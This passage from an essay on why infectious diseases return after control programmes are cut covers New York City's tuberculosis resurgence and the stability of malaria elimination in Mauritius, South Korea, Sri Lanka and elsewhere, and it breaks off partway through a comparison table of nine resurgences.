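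History gives some reason to think that animals matter less for *gambiense*. The disease disappeared from Guinea's inland forests by the 1960s without any documented large-scale tsetse control, so treating people seems to have been enough. But farmers were also clearing forest at the time, which may have reduced contact with the flies, and some transmission could have gone unseen after control was relaxed in 1962. A few cases appeared in the forest in 2003, 2004 and 2006. They might have come from animals, from people who had carried the parasite for decades, or from people who had travelled to the coast.

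How a programme can stop depends on what sustains transmission. If only patients do, the programme can in principle find and treat the last of them. If people without symptoms do as well, it will have to treat people who test positive for antibodies but have no parasites visible under a microscope. That would be hard to justify with melarsoprol but might be acceptable with acoziborole. If animals sustain transmission, tsetse control may have to continue after the last human case. Guinea's programme plans to test domestic animals, analyse the blood in the guts of tsetse flies and run a large antibody survey to estimate how many people carry the parasite outside the bloodstream.

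## Tuberculosis in New York City after its control programme was cut

Tuberculosis cases in New York City nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, even though the city in the 1970s had large hospitals, an experienced health department and drugs that could cure nearly every patient who took them for long enough. Yaws and sleeping sickness, by contrast, came back mostly in remote districts with few clinics.

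The bacterium *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* usually attacks the lungs and spreads through the air when a patient coughs. Most people who breathe it in develop a latent infection, which causes no symptoms and cannot spread to others but may turn into active disease years or decades later. *New York City Annual Tuberculosis (TB) Summary 2025* (Angulo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,065 cases in the city in 1910 and 7,717 in 1950, so many older residents must have carried latent infections in the 1970s.

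### Why treatment takes months

Antibiotics make most patients feel well within weeks and soon stop them infecting others. But some slow-growing bacteria survive much longer, and these can multiply and bring the disease back if the patient stops treatment early. In the 1980s a course of treatment took at least six months.

Stopping and restarting treatment can also make the drugs useless. The two most important drugs are isoniazid and rifampicin. Roughly one tuberculosis bacterium in a million has a mutation that protects it from isoniazid, and roughly one in a hundred million has a mutation that protects it from rifampicin. A patient with a hundred million bacteria carries about a hundred that isoniazid cannot kill and perhaps one that rifampicin cannot kill. The chance that any of them can survive both drugs is about one in a million, so the two work very well together.

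If the patient takes only isoniazid for a while, perhaps because the other pills ran out or caused nausea, the hundred resistant bacteria survive and multiply. By the time there are a hundred million again, all resist isoniazid and about one also resists rifampicin. If the patient goes back to taking both drugs, only rifampicin still works, and that one bacterium can multiply into a population that neither drug can kill. The patient then has multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and can pass it on to people who have never missed a pill.

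The most reliable way to prevent this is directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient swallow each dose. It needs staff who visit patients for months and go looking for those who miss appointments.

### How the programme came apart

By the 1970s most patients no longer spent their treatment in hospital, so the programme depended on clinics and visiting staff. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern* (Reichman, 1991), an editorial by a New Jersey lung specialist, describes what happened to the programme's funding.

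| Period | Change in funding |
|---|---|
| 1968–73 | New York spends about $40 million a year on tuberculosis, after a task force under Mayor John Lindsay |
| 1970–72 | The federal government phases out its tuberculosis grants, worth over $20 million nationally in 1969; states get general grants that they may spend on other things |
| 1974–78 | The city nearly runs out of money; tuberculosis spending is $23–25 million in 1978 |
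| 1979 | New York State ends the contract that had paid for half the programme |
| 1980 | Direct federal support falls to $283,000, from $1.4 million the year before |

Consumer prices rose by nearly half between 1973 and 1978, so the cut to the programme over those five years was about 60% in real terms, before the state withdrew. The city's tuberculosis bureau shrank to 140 staff and eight clinics, according to TB Online's *New York City struggling to contain rising TB cases*. Federal tuberculosis grants returned in 1982, with $1 million for the whole country.

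Reichman calls this cycle of success, cuts and resurgence the "U-shaped curve of concern". He cites his own 1972 paper for the name, so he was warning about the cycle just after the federal grants ended.

### From about 1,300 cases to 3,811

| Year | Cases in New York City |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,590 |
| 1978 | About 1,300 |
| 1980 | 1,514 |
| 1984 | About 1,600 |
| 1990 | 3,506 |
| 1992 | 3,811 |

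The 1978 and 1984 figures are calculated back from the 1992 peak using the published increases. Cases halved between 1970 and 1978, while the grants were ending and the city was cutting its own spending. Many cases came from old latent infections, which became fewer each year as older residents died, regardless of the programme. An official who judged the cuts by the 1978 count would have concluded that they had done no harm.

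Tuberculosis cases doubled about every nine years on average from 1978 to 1992. They rose by only about 5% between 1980 and 1984, then by 139% over the next eight years, a doubling time of about six and a half years. Cases from recent transmission must have grown faster than the total, because the total also includes cases from old latent infections. Part of the rise just after 1978 may be an artefact of a change in counting. That year the city began counting people as new cases if they had already had tuberculosis more than a year earlier, and hospitals may have taken time to follow the new rule.

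*Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) reports that early in the epidemic New York City did not routinely collect data on drug resistance, HIV, patients' countries of origin or whether they had finished treatment, so it had hardly any of the information needed to understand the rise. Officials wrongly assumed that tuberculosis was a problem of immigrants. The city recognised the need for action in 1987 but did not carry out a clear plan until 1992. The detection delay was therefore about fourteen years from the lowest point, compared with about five in Sri Lanka and twelve in India, although New York had known about the problem for the last five of those years.

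### The patients who disappeared in Harlem

Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, studied 224 consecutive tuberculosis patients admitted to a large public hospital in Harlem in the first nine months of 1988. They recorded each patient's housing, drug use and HIV status, then tried to track everyone after discharge.

The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment. It lost contact with 159 (89%), who did not complete the treatment. Within a year, 48 were back in hospital with active tuberculosis. The hospital treated them and discharged 40 on drugs again, then lost contact with at least 35 of those. It could diagnose the disease and start the right drugs, but nobody could make sure that patients took them for the remaining months.

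These patients were unusually hard to treat. About two-thirds were homeless or had unstable housing, 64% used crack or injected drugs, and half had HIV. Citywide, 40% of patients failed to complete treatment in 1989. That is much lower than 89%, but it still meant that well over a thousand people a year stopped early.

Patients without AIDS or its early symptoms were more likely to drop out of treatment than those who had them. The HIV epidemic therefore cannot explain why so many patients failed to finish treatment, although it helps explain why so many caught tuberculosis. Homelessness and alcoholism also made dropping out more likely.

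### Drug resistance

Frieden, Sterling and colleagues (1993), in *The Emergence of Drug-Resistant Tuberculosis in New York City*, tested bacteria from 466 patients, nearly everyone in the city with a positive culture reported in April 1991. They found that 26% of the samples were resistant to the drug isoniazid and 19% were multidrug-resistant. Among patients with AIDS, 80% of those with resistant bacteria had died by January 1992, compared with 47% of those whose bacteria were not resistant.

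Earlier treatment for tuberculosis was the strongest predictor of resistance. Previously treated patients had 2.7 times the odds of having resistant bacteria. Resistance may partly explain the earlier treatment, since resistant tuberculosis is harder to cure and more likely to need repeat treatment. In *Emergence of fluoroquinolone-resistant tuberculosis in New York City*, Sullivan, Palumbo and colleagues traced the origin of resistance in 22 patients whose bacteria were resistant to the fluoroquinolones, a family of reserve drugs. Inadequate or inappropriate treatment had produced the resistance in 16 of them. The other six had caught bacteria that were already resistant, five of them in hospital.

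Once resistant strains existed, they spread from patient to patient. Hayward and Coker describe a genetic comparison of bacteria from 344 of the patients of April 1991. In 37% of these patients, the strain matched another patient's, a sign of recent transmission. Among those with multidrug-resistant disease, the share was 53%. Hayward and Coker conclude that failed treatment contributed to multidrug resistance, but that its rapid growth came mainly from patients with HIV infecting one another on hospital wards.

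Neglect of treatment led to drug-resistant tuberculosis in the city, whereas Sri Lanka's mosquitoes became resistant to DDT through its use. New York therefore faced a more dangerous disease than the one it had stopped controlling.

### HIV, homelessness and immigration

HIV destroys the immune cells that keep a latent infection in check, and people with HIV can fall ill within months of breathing in the bacteria. Early in the epidemic, 38% of the city's patients with confirmed tuberculosis were known to have HIV. The sharp acceleration in cases after 1984 also coincides with the spread of AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981. Cases had stopped falling in 1978, so HIV probably did not start the rise, but it is very unlikely that cases would have more than doubled in eight years without it.

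Homelessness and crowding also helped tuberculosis spread. New York had an estimated 86,000 homeless people in 1990, and by 1992 homeless people accounted for up to a quarter of the city's tuberculosis cases. In shelters, jails and hospital wards, infectious people shared air with people with HIV. *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis* (Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues, 2006) argues that the budget cuts of the 1970s also worsened living conditions and so contributed to the epidemics of tuberculosis, HIV and homicide. If this is right, some of these other causes were partly results of the cuts.

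The evidence against immigration as the main cause is better, because the epidemic grew and shrank almost entirely among people born in the United States. According to city government figures, about 675 of the patients in 1992, or 17.7%, came from abroad. By 2001 that number had risen to 831, while the number of other patients had fallen from more than 3,100 to 430.

### Supervised treatment and the fall in cases

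The city began to rebuild its control programme in 1992, and the bureau eventually had more than 600 staff. In *Tuberculosis in New York City*, Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues (1995) report that the number of patients on directly observed therapy rose from fewer than 100 to nearly 1,300 by 1994. Incentives described in *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries* included the equivalent of $100 a month for patients with both tuberculosis and HIV who kept to their treatment, and a $25 voucher for prisoners who went to a clinic after their release. The city could also detain patients who refused treatment, but Hayward and Coker write that incentives and flexible appointments greatly reduced the need for this.

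Cases fell by 21% in two years. This is the best evidence that the programme's lapse had been sustaining the epidemic, because HIV and homelessness persisted, and the drug combinations that transformed HIV treatment arrived only in 1996. Cases dropped by more than 20% among homeless people, patients with HIV, and Black and Hispanic New Yorkers, whose tuberculosis was likely to come from recent transmission. They rose among elderly and foreign-born people, whose disease usually comes from old infections that supervised treatment of current patients cannot prevent. A general change in the weather, the population or reporting would be unlikely to produce this difference between groups.

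Frieden led the city's tuberculosis bureau at the time, so he and his colleagues were assessing their own work. They checked for unreported cases and found very few, but two other explanations for the decline are harder to rule out. The first is that hospitals, shelters and jails were improving their infection control in the same years. By 1997 the city had 400 isolation rooms that keep infectious air from escaping. Since multidrug-resistant strains had spread mainly in hospitals, these rooms may have contributed as much as the supervised pills to the 91% fall in that form of the disease between 1992 and 1998. The second is that AIDS was killing many of the people most likely to develop tuberculosis, which would have reduced cases even without a programme. However, AIDS deaths had been mounting for years while tuberculosis was still rising, so they don't easily explain why the rise ended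 in 1992.

Cases kept falling after 1994. Hayward and Coker write that they were down 59% from the peak by 1998, which would leave about 1,560. They also write that there were fewer than 1,000, but the city still counted 1,311 in 2000. The 59% fall means cases halved in a little under five years, somewhat faster than they had doubled before the peak. By 2004 they were 72% below the peak.

### What the cuts saved and what the epidemic cost

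By 1995 the epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. The city spent about $16 million less on tuberculosis in 1978 than in 1973, and at that rate it would have taken over sixty years to save $1 billion.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because prices roughly tripled between 1973 and 1991. In 1991 dollars, the budget was about $123 million in 1973 and about $50 million in 1978. The cut was therefore worth about $73 million a year, or about $950 million over the thirteen years from 1979 to 1991. If the city had needed a programme as large as the 1973 one throughout those years, the cuts would have saved about as much as the epidemic had cost by 1995.

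The city probably did not need a programme of the earlier size, since cases had halved by 1978. A programme two-thirds as large would have cost about $420 million more over those years than spending at the 1978 level, which is less than half the cost of the epidemic. Both estimates of the saving would be higher if they included the state and federal money withdrawn after 1978. The cuts still cost more than they saved, though perhaps by less than the raw figures suggest. These figures also leave out deaths from tuberculosis in the city, which rose from 143 in 1980 to 256 in 1990.

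Freudenberg and colleagues estimate a much larger gap for the tuberculosis, HIV and homicide epidemics together, with control costing more than $50 billion in 2004 dollars and the fiscal crisis saving $10 billion. Their total depends on how much of the HIV and homicide epidemics they attribute to the city's budget cuts, which is far harder to establish than the link between unfinished treatment and tuberculosis.

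### A second round of cuts

After cases fell into the hundreds, the city and the federal government cut tuberculosis funding again. TB Online reports that by 2014 it had fallen by more than half, to about $23 million. Treatment Action Group (2018), which campaigns for more tuberculosis funding, told the city council that several clinics had closed. It also put the average cost of a drug-resistant case at $294,000.

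Tuberculosis did not return as it had in the 1980s. Cases kept falling until 2020, but by about 5% a year, compared with 10% before 2004. The smaller programme still followed patients through treatment, and the great majority of its patients had been infected in other countries. The city was able to halve its spending without the control reproduction number (Rc) rising above 1.

Cases then rose from 444 in 2020 to 832 in 2024, the highest number since 2008. The 2020 count was probably too low to be a fair baseline, because the Covid-19 pandemic reduced travel and kept people away from clinics. Compared with the 559 cases in 2019, the rise was 49%. Healthbeat (2025) reports that New York State cut its reimbursement for public health work in 2019, for New York City alone, and that health officials said this had limited their tuberculosis work. The cut cost the city up to $90 million a year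 across all services. It is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase, because in 2025, 90% of patients came from abroad and only 14% had a strain closely matching another patient's.

The city has also kept up treatment. Of the patients counted in 2024, 83% completed it and 7% dropped out of contact. Most of those in directly observed therapy now take at least some of their pills on video. In 2025 the city found ten new patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Schulman questions DOHMH on tuberculosis funding and cases* (2025), the council and the health department discussed $7.2 million for tuberculosis in the 2026 budget, to pay for case managers, contact tracing and the staff of three clinics. Elsewhere in the country, supervision of treatment is already losing funding. Truthout's *Public Health Agencies Struggle to Keep Up With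 Rising Tuberculosis Cases* describes an Iowa county where the state stopped helping to pay for home visits because there were too many patients.

The city's cases fell by 11% in 2025, to 743. Patients who had been in the United States for less than a year accounted for nearly all of the drop, falling from 120 to 36, so the obvious explanation is fewer arrivals. Angulo and colleagues worry that some New Yorkers are also avoiding doctors because of the cost or their immigration status. Hospitals are the first to report 85% of the city's cases, so detection depends largely on patients seeking care. If people were delaying care, those who did come should have been sicker. But the share of lung patients with bacteria visible under the microscope was 54% in both years, and the share with cavities in their lungs went from 22% to 20%, though neither figure includes people who never see a doctor.

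## Countries where malaria did not return

Tuberculosis did not return to New York City after its second round of cuts. Malaria likewise did not spread again in dozens of countries that had eliminated it and stopped most of their spraying, even though infected travellers kept arriving. These countries are the best evidence against the view that a disease returns whenever a control programme relaxes.

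Smith and colleagues combined a list of countries, sorted by whether their attempt to eliminate malaria had succeeded, with the collection of documented resurgences that Cohen and colleagues had published a year earlier.

| Result of the attempt | Countries | Countries with a later resurgence |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria eliminated | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Malaria reduced but not eliminated | 49 | 36 (73%) |

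*Population-level effects of clinical immunity to malaria* (Keegan and Dushoff, 2013) reports that 75 of 79 countries that eliminated malaria between 1945 and 2010 were still free of it.

Cohen and colleagues left out outbreaks that did not last, such as 22 cases in Trinidad in 1994–95 and an outbreak in Jamaica 44 years after elimination. A looser definition of resurgence would count these as failures, but short outbreaks are expected where Rc is below 1.

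Chiyaka, Tatem and colleagues (2013), in *The Stability of Malaria Elimination*, call the end of the eradication programme a natural experiment. When its money ran out in 1969, some countries had eliminated malaria and others were still working towards it. However, chance did not decide which countries were in each group, as it would in a real experiment, because richer countries with less malaria tended to eliminate it first.

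### Estimating Rc after elimination

In a country without local malaria, every new chain of infections starts with an imported case. While Rc is below 1, each imported case leads on average to Rc / (1 − Rc) local ones, so a count of both kinds gives an estimate:

Rc = local cases / (local cases + imported cases)

Chiyaka and colleagues found usable records for 30 countries, with 249,250 imported cases and 4,993 local ones. The pooled cases give an Rc of about 0.02. The published average is higher, at 0.04, because it is a mean of yearly estimates, and a few large outbreaks in Armenia, Greece, Mauritius and Turkmenistan raise it. About 85% of the yearly estimates were below 0.01.

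Malaria once sustained itself in all 30 countries, so their R0 must have been above 1. A fall from at least 1 to 0.02 is at least 50-fold, the figure Smith and colleagues give. A fall to 0.04 would be at least 25-fold. At an Rc of 0.02, a hundred infected travellers cause about two local cases, and Rc would have to rise 50-fold before malaria could spread on its own.

The true value may be lower still, because countries may record fewer than half of their imported cases, perhaps only a sixth. They seldom miss a whole chain of local transmission, since staff investigate every local case they find. However, the estimate applies to the places where infected travellers go, which are mostly cities. It is also a poor guide to R0, because the mosquitoes in some of these countries can still transmit malaria.

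*How absolute is zero?* (2010) explains that even a low Rc leaves some risk. At an Rc of 0.25, an imported case has a more than 20% chance of infecting at least one other person. The United States has about 1,200 imported cases a year, which would start more than 250 local chains at that Rc. Its recorded local cases include three in Virginia in 2002 and eight in Florida, so its Rc must be far below 0.25.

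### Why malaria stayed away

Countries that eliminated malaria had an average income of $7,598 per person at the time, against $2,069 in those that fell short, and three times as many doctors. In 1900, about 20% of their people carried the parasite, against 33% in the others. Malaria had also been declining in Britain, the United States and parts of Europe since the late nineteenth century, long before DDT. Better houses kept mosquitoes out, and in the American South mechanised farming moved poor sharecroppers away from the worst-affected places.

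Smith and colleagues doubt that wealth is enough to explain why malaria stayed away. After they accounted for whether a country had eliminated malaria, neither income, the supply of doctors nor malaria prevalence in 1900 reliably predicted a resurgence. South Korea, with $3,570 per person, was the poorest country where malaria returned after elimination, and 14 poorer countries have kept it out. But malaria returned in only four of the 50 countries, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of income, and the result was fairly close to statistical significance. If wealth helps mainly by enabling countries to eliminate malaria, controlling for elimination also hides much of its effect.

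Under the 1950s plan, a country qualified for the list only after it had stopped general spraying and then gone three years without local transmission. A country whose Rc rose above 1 once the insecticide wore off would usually fail this test and be counted as unsuccessful. Many of the 50 had therefore already shown that they could manage without full spraying. They did remain stable, but reaching zero may have been more a sign of that stability than its cause.

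A country that eliminates malaria might grow richer and build better houses, but Smith and colleagues find the direct evidence for this weak. A control campaign can also wipe out a mosquito species locally. Nobody has found *Anopheles funestus* in Mauritius since the DDT campaign of 1948 to 1952. South Africa also cleared the species from much of the country, and it stayed rare for a while after the government switched to other insecticides. Then mosquitoes resistant to the new insecticides arrived, and malaria resurged. These cases show that spraying can lower R0 itself, but they are too few to explain why malaria did not return in 46 countries.

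A person without immunity usually gets a fever about ten days after *Plasmodium falciparum* enters the body. The forms of the parasite that infect mosquitoes take about 12 days to mature, so a patient who is treated promptly is infectious for a few days at most, and only slightly. An untreated patient can be infectious for six to eight months. The parasite also needs about two weeks to develop inside the mosquito, so a health service has roughly a month to respond before the next round of cases.

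This explanation fits the countries where malaria did not return, because hardly anyone there has the immunity that lets an infection go unnoticed. It fits *Plasmodium vivax* less well, because the parasite's infectious forms mature much faster and it can relapse from the liver. *P. vivax* caused the resurgences in both Mauritius and South Korea.

Armenia eliminated malaria by 1963, then let its mosquito control slip, and mosquito numbers rose. According to Nasir and colleagues, malaria still stayed away for thirty years because health staff kept finding and treating imported cases. By 1991 the country had no insecticide, and a shortage of fuel and transport limited surveys. Refugees and soldiers then brought in infections from the Karabakh war, at a time when there was no primaquine to clear the parasite from the liver. Local transmission resumed in 1994, and in 1996 Armenia recorded 347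 cases, 149 of them local. It eliminated malaria again, and WHO certified it malaria-free in 2011.

The places that suit malaria best are remote, and few travellers visit them. Smith and colleagues compared a world map of falciparum transmission with a map of travel times. In more than half of the countries that still had malaria, the average Rc in places more than four hours from a large town was over 100 times the Rc in towns. A business traveller who comes home to a capital city with malaria is therefore a small danger compared with an infected labourer who walks across a border to a farm. If this is a large part of why malaria did not return, a national Rc of 0.02 is a poor guide to what would happen in a remote valley, and it could hide places where malaria would spread explosively.

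The four explanations are compatible, and Smith and colleagues think that different ones apply in different countries. However, most of the 50 countries stopped spraying but kept some means of finding cases. Nasir and colleagues list the measures in 16 certified countries, and all 16 include some form of surveillance. Singapore, for example, has required malaria tests for foreign workers since 1997, and Brunei keeps a malaria vigilance unit. Surveillance in practice may be less thorough than the published plans. Still, these countries are much better evidence that a government can safely stop spraying than that it can safely stop surveillance.

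### Two stable states

In the standard theory, Rc alone decides whether malaria spreads in a place or dies out. Smith and colleagues suggest that in some places, either no malaria or a high level of it could be stable with the same mosquitoes and clinics. This is because people with partial immunity feel well, so they seek no treatment and may infect mosquitoes for months, while people without immunity take drugs that end the infection.

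Keegan and Dushoff simulated this with illustrative values. In one run, an infection in a person without immunity caused 0.75 new infections on average, and an infection in a partly immune person caused 2.625. If, as a simplification, these two numbers never change, the average for the whole population depends on the share of infections that are in partly immune people.

| Share of infections in partly immune people | New infections per infection |
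|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1.13 |
| 50% | 1.69 |

Each malaria infection causes more than one other, on average, once about 13% of people have immunity. In a country that has cleared malaria, almost no one is immune, so an outbreak that starts with a few travellers dies out. Where malaria has been common for years, many people are immune, so the disease continues and keeps renewing their immunity. In the simulation, malaria died out when 5% of a population without immunity started off infected, but it persisted, with the same parameter values, when the population started with established malaria.

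In the model of Smith and colleagues, whether malaria can return depends on where R0 falls relative to two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, malaria always dies out. Above the higher one, an imported case can restart transmission unless mosquito control continues. Between them, the outcome depends on the place's recent history. A programme there could stop spraying with little risk if it waited some years after the last infection, until people had lost their immunity. If it stopped sooner, malaria would return.

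Griffin (2016) challenges this explanation in *Is a reproduction number of one a threshold for Plasmodium falciparum malaria elimination?* Immunity hides infections, but it also reduces the number of parasites in the blood, so mosquitoes that bite a partly immune person are less likely to become infected. To test which effect is larger, Griffin used two detailed models that researchers had fitted to African data on infection, illness and infectiousness by age. With the best-fitting values, neither model had a second stable state below an R0 of 1. In one model, the probability of such a state was 4% if clinics effectively treated 95% of people with symptoms, and 13% if they treated all of them. None of the 14 versions of the other model had one.

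Experiments in which mosquitoes fed on people in high-transmission areas also support Griffin, because older children and adults, who have the most immunity, infected fewer mosquitoes than young children did. The data are on falciparum in Africa, mostly from places with moderate or high transmission, and they don't show what happens with vivax. The evidence for the simpler models that produce two stable states is weaker, because nobody had fitted them to data on how infectious people are.

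Two stable states could also arise without immunity playing a part. A team that can trace and treat the contacts of 20 patients a month may hold Rc below 1 when there are ten patients but fail when there are 200. Smith and colleagues expect outbreak response to keep zero malaria stable over a far wider range of conditions than ordinary clinics can. Griffin's models include treatment of the sick but not outbreak response, so his result is not evidence against this effect.

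### Mauritius

Mauritius had as much malaria as many countries on the African mainland. In 1946, 65% of its schoolchildren carried the parasite. *Preventing the Reintroduction of Malaria in Mauritius* (Tatarsky, Aboobakar et al., 2011) describes how the island eliminated malaria in 1969, received WHO certification in 1973 and lost control of the disease again in 1975.

The government had merged the malaria service into the general health services in 1968 and its laboratory a year later. By 1975 the surveillance and laboratory teams had half the staff they needed, and clinic staff were unwilling to test for malaria. Blood slides took nine days to reach the laboratory, although newspapers reached every part of the island within three hours. Staff were supposed to follow up passengers from malarious countries for 42 days, but in 1969 they did so for only 27%.

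Spraying had shrunk to a few hundred houses and the ports. The prevalence of *Anopheles* mosquitoes indoors rose from 0.4% in 1967 to 28% in 1972. Rainwater collected on the flat roofs of new concrete houses. The number of arrivals increased almost fourfold between 1968 and 1975. After a cyclone, workers came from India to help rebuild, and in 1975 health staff found 41 cases in a community of migrant workers near the capital. Mosquitoes were already plentiful three years before the outbreak, so the cyclone probably triggered a resurgence to which the island was already vulnerable. People often blame the cyclone because it left pools where mosquitoes could breed.

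Local cases in Mauritius peaked at 623 in 1982, and the last one occurred in 1997. The outbreak grew more slowly than Sri Lanka's, but more than twenty years passed before Mauritius was free of local malaria again. From 1982 to 1988 the country spent $4.43 per person a year, in 2008 dollars, on its second elimination campaign. It has since continued to treat breeding sites across the island with larvicide, spray at the ports and follow up travellers, which cost $2.06 per person in 2008. The seven-year campaign therefore cost as much as about 15 years of prevention.

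The most expensive part, passenger screening, finds few infections. In 2008 officers contacted 148,642 arrivals and tested the quarter who had symptoms. Tatarsky and colleagues estimate that screening misses 86% of infected arrivals, though clinics and contact tracing later find about half of the missed cases. In their simulations, the yearly risk of local transmission was 3% at an Rc of 0.1 and 17% at 0.25. If the risk were 17%, the probability of ten straight years without local transmission would be only about 15%, so Rc is probably nearer 0.1.

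Researchers who studied Mauritius conclude that a country as exposed as Mauritius cannot expect to cut its spending dramatically after elimination. Two of them, Cohen and Smith, were also among the researchers who emphasised in 2013 how stable elimination is. The two findings are compatible if Mauritius is one of the places where mosquito control has to continue. Neighbouring Réunion has the same mosquito, and *Status of imported malaria on Réunion Island in 2016* reports only three cases since 2000 in which mosquitoes passed on malaria from an imported case. But Réunion spends nearly $4 more per person than Mauritius on keeping malaria out, so its record doesn't show what would happen without that effort.

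### South Korea

After WHO declared South Korea free of malaria in 1979, the country had only two scattered cases, both in the 1980s, until 1993. That year, doctors diagnosed vivax malaria in a soldier and two civilians, according to *Decreasing incidence of Plasmodium vivax in the Republic of Korea during 2010–2012*. The soldier had served near the Demilitarized Zone and had not travelled to any country with malaria. In *Reemergence of Plasmodium vivax malaria in the republic of Korea*, Feighner, Pak and colleagues (1998) write that cases tripled every year and passed 1,600 in 1997. Growth from three cases to 1,600 in four years is closer to a fivefold rise each year, or a doubling about every five months. *Distribution of malaria vectors and incidence of vivax malaria* reports a peak of 4,142 cases in 2000.

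Infected mosquitoes probably brought malaria back to South Korea from North Korea, crossing a strip only four kilometres wide. Abandoned rice fields in the strip bred mosquitoes, and large numbers of soldiers spent their nights nearby. Poverty and neglected clinics do not explain the return, since South Korea had grown much richer since 1979, and better housing and health services had helped it reach zero cases.

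How much of the epidemic came from local spread is less clear. If all of it did, a generation time of 60 days implies an Rc of about 1.3 near the border. If Rc was only 0.5, half of all cases must have come directly from mosquitoes infected in the North, and the rise in the South would have followed a rise in the North. The army gave its soldiers preventive drugs on a large scale, and the share of cases among soldiers and recent veterans fell from 90.5% in 1994 to 57.1% in 2001. Cases dropped to 826 in 2004, rose above 1,000 again and then declined to 385 in 2013. Nasir and colleagues count 501 in 2018. The South, though rich and equipped with good clinics, had thus failed for 25 years to return to zero cases while it shared a border with an untreated reservoir.

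### Why six cases were not zero

Sri Lanka had only six local malaria cases and 11 imported ones in 1963, which gives an Rc of 6 / 17, or 0.35. That value would have been safe if it had described the island without spraying, but much of the country still had DDT on its walls for part of that year. The countries with an Rc of 0.02 had kept malaria out for years, mostly without such protection.

The count of six also left out dormant infections in rural areas with many mosquitoes. Unlike imported infections, these did not have to reach such an area first. Countries that eliminated malaria had cleared the infections from these last areas, which are usually the most favourable to transmission.

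Loss of immunity did not protect Sri Lanka from a malaria epidemic. Malaria had been uncommon there for about ten years, and Keegan and Dushoff report that people lose their immunity to malaria's symptoms within three to five years without exposure. Most Sri Lankans should therefore have fallen ill when infected, and could have been treated. The epidemic spread anyway, probably because R0 in the dry zone was too high for such a slow health service to control it. If malaria can be stable both at zero cases and at an endemic level, Sri Lanka in 1963 was outside the range of conditions where it stays at zero without intervention.

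### Since 2013

WHO certified seven more countries as malaria-free between 2015 and 2019: the Maldives, Sri Lanka, Kyrgyzstan, Paraguay, Uzbekistan, Algeria and Argentina. This brought the total since 1955 to 38. The returns of malaria that Nasir and colleagues describe in their 2020 review all began before 2000, though they examined only five countries closely. Greece had an outbreak in 2011, decades after malaria had disappeared there, but it did not lead to a lasting return of the disease in the records that Smith and colleagues used.

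*Estimating spatiotemporally varying malaria reproduction numbers in a near elimination setting* used a newer method to reconstruct who probably infected whom in El Salvador. The average Rc had been below 1 since 2010, but some patients still infected more than one other person and set off small outbreaks. Imported cases infected more people than local ones did. This is evidence against the idea that travellers mostly end up in places where malaria is unlikely to spread, at least in a small country with land borders. The researchers expected the chance of such outbreaks to fall below 5% by 2023 if importation and control continued as they were.

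### Places with intense transmission

Smith and colleagues expect elimination to be stable where R0 is low or moderate and the health system is strong, but they doubt it would be as stable where transmission is intense. They think countries in parts of sub-Saharan Africa would be highly unlikely to stay free of malaria without enormous continuing investment in mosquito control. Clinics would have to treat nearly every infection within days to make up for so many mosquitoes, and some infections cause no symptoms even in people without immunity.

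Mauritius is the closest test of whether mainland African countries could keep malaria from returning, because it started with similar levels of infection. It has stayed free of malaria since 1998, but it is an island, it lost one of its two malaria-carrying mosquito species, and it spent $247 per person on health. Several African governments spend less than $20 per person, so spending $2 per person each year on malaria after eliminating it would take more than a tenth of their health budgets.

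## How often, how fast and why diseases come back

Malaria's resurgences are the best documented, because Cohen and colleagues tried to find every published case. In August 2011 they searched the main medical databases and WHO's libraries for articles that combined "malaria" with "resurgence", "re-emergence" or a related word, then checked the references in those articles. Of 927 records, they read 393 in full and kept 208. These described 75 resurgences in 61 countries, the earliest beginning in Spain in 1936 and the latest in Panama in 2001.

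Two reviewers then recorded every cause that anyone had suggested for each resurgence.

| Suggested cause | Resurgences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker control programme | 68 | 91% |
| Greater potential for transmission, such as migration, new farmland or weather | 44 | 59% |
| Technical problems, mainly resistance to insecticides or drugs | 24 | 32% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because most observers blamed several causes. Among the 68 weaker programmes, they most often blamed a shortage of money or supplies, followed by complacency or poor execution (32 cases), war or disaster (17) and a deliberate decision to stop (17).

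The review lists a first and last year for 72 of the 75 resurgences. Their median length was eight years, and about half lasted between five and twelve. The resurgence in Garki lasted one year and the one in Myanmar lasted forty, but the review counts each as one event. Just over half of the 75 began in the 1960s or 1970s, when countries were leaving the attack phase and the global eradication programme was losing its funding.

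The evidence on causes is thin. Of the 273 explanations Cohen and colleagues collected, only 45 (16%) rested on detailed analysis, and the rest were assertions. Weak programmes were the explanation in 27 of the 45 (60%). Cohen and colleagues take this as support for their main finding, which links 91% of resurgences to weakened programmes, but a share of explanations can't confirm a share of resurgences. They also give inconsistent figures for how many of the 68 weakened programmes were due to money problems, with 39 (57%) in the summary and 37 (54%) in the main text. They add that people who work for a national programme may be reluctant to blame it.

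How much resistance mattered depends partly on what counts as a cause. Cohen and colleagues consider it secondary, because Indonesia greatly reduced malaria by intensifying its work even though both mosquitoes and parasites were resistant. But a programme whose mosquitoes survive DDT has to buy a more expensive insecticide, and if it then runs out of money, observers may blame a lack of funding even though resistance raised its costs. In Nicaragua in 1960, resistance and a shortage of funds occurred together. Keusch, Kilama and colleagues (2010), in *The Global Health System*, give more weight to technical causes, namely the spread of chloroquine resistance and the near end of DDT production, but also cite shrinking budgets.

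### Nine returns compared

The table lists nine returns in order of doubling time. Some doubling times are based on reported cases and others on the share of people infected, and each is an average over the whole rise.

| Case | Level before the return | What stopped | Time to peak or old level | Doubling time | Detection delay | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, Garki | 1–5% infected, 1973 | Spraying and drugs | About 1 year | About 3 months | None | None attempted |
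| Malaria, Sri Lanka | 17 cases, 1963 | General spraying | 6 years | 4.8 months | About 5 years | Last local case in 2012 |
| Malaria, Unguja (Zanzibar) | Under 5% infected, 1967 | Spraying | At most 6 years | Under 2 years | Unknown | Low again by 2009 |
| Malaria, Mauritius | No local cases, 1969–74 | Most spraying, much case-finding | 7 years | About 21 months | About 7 years | Last local case in 1997 |
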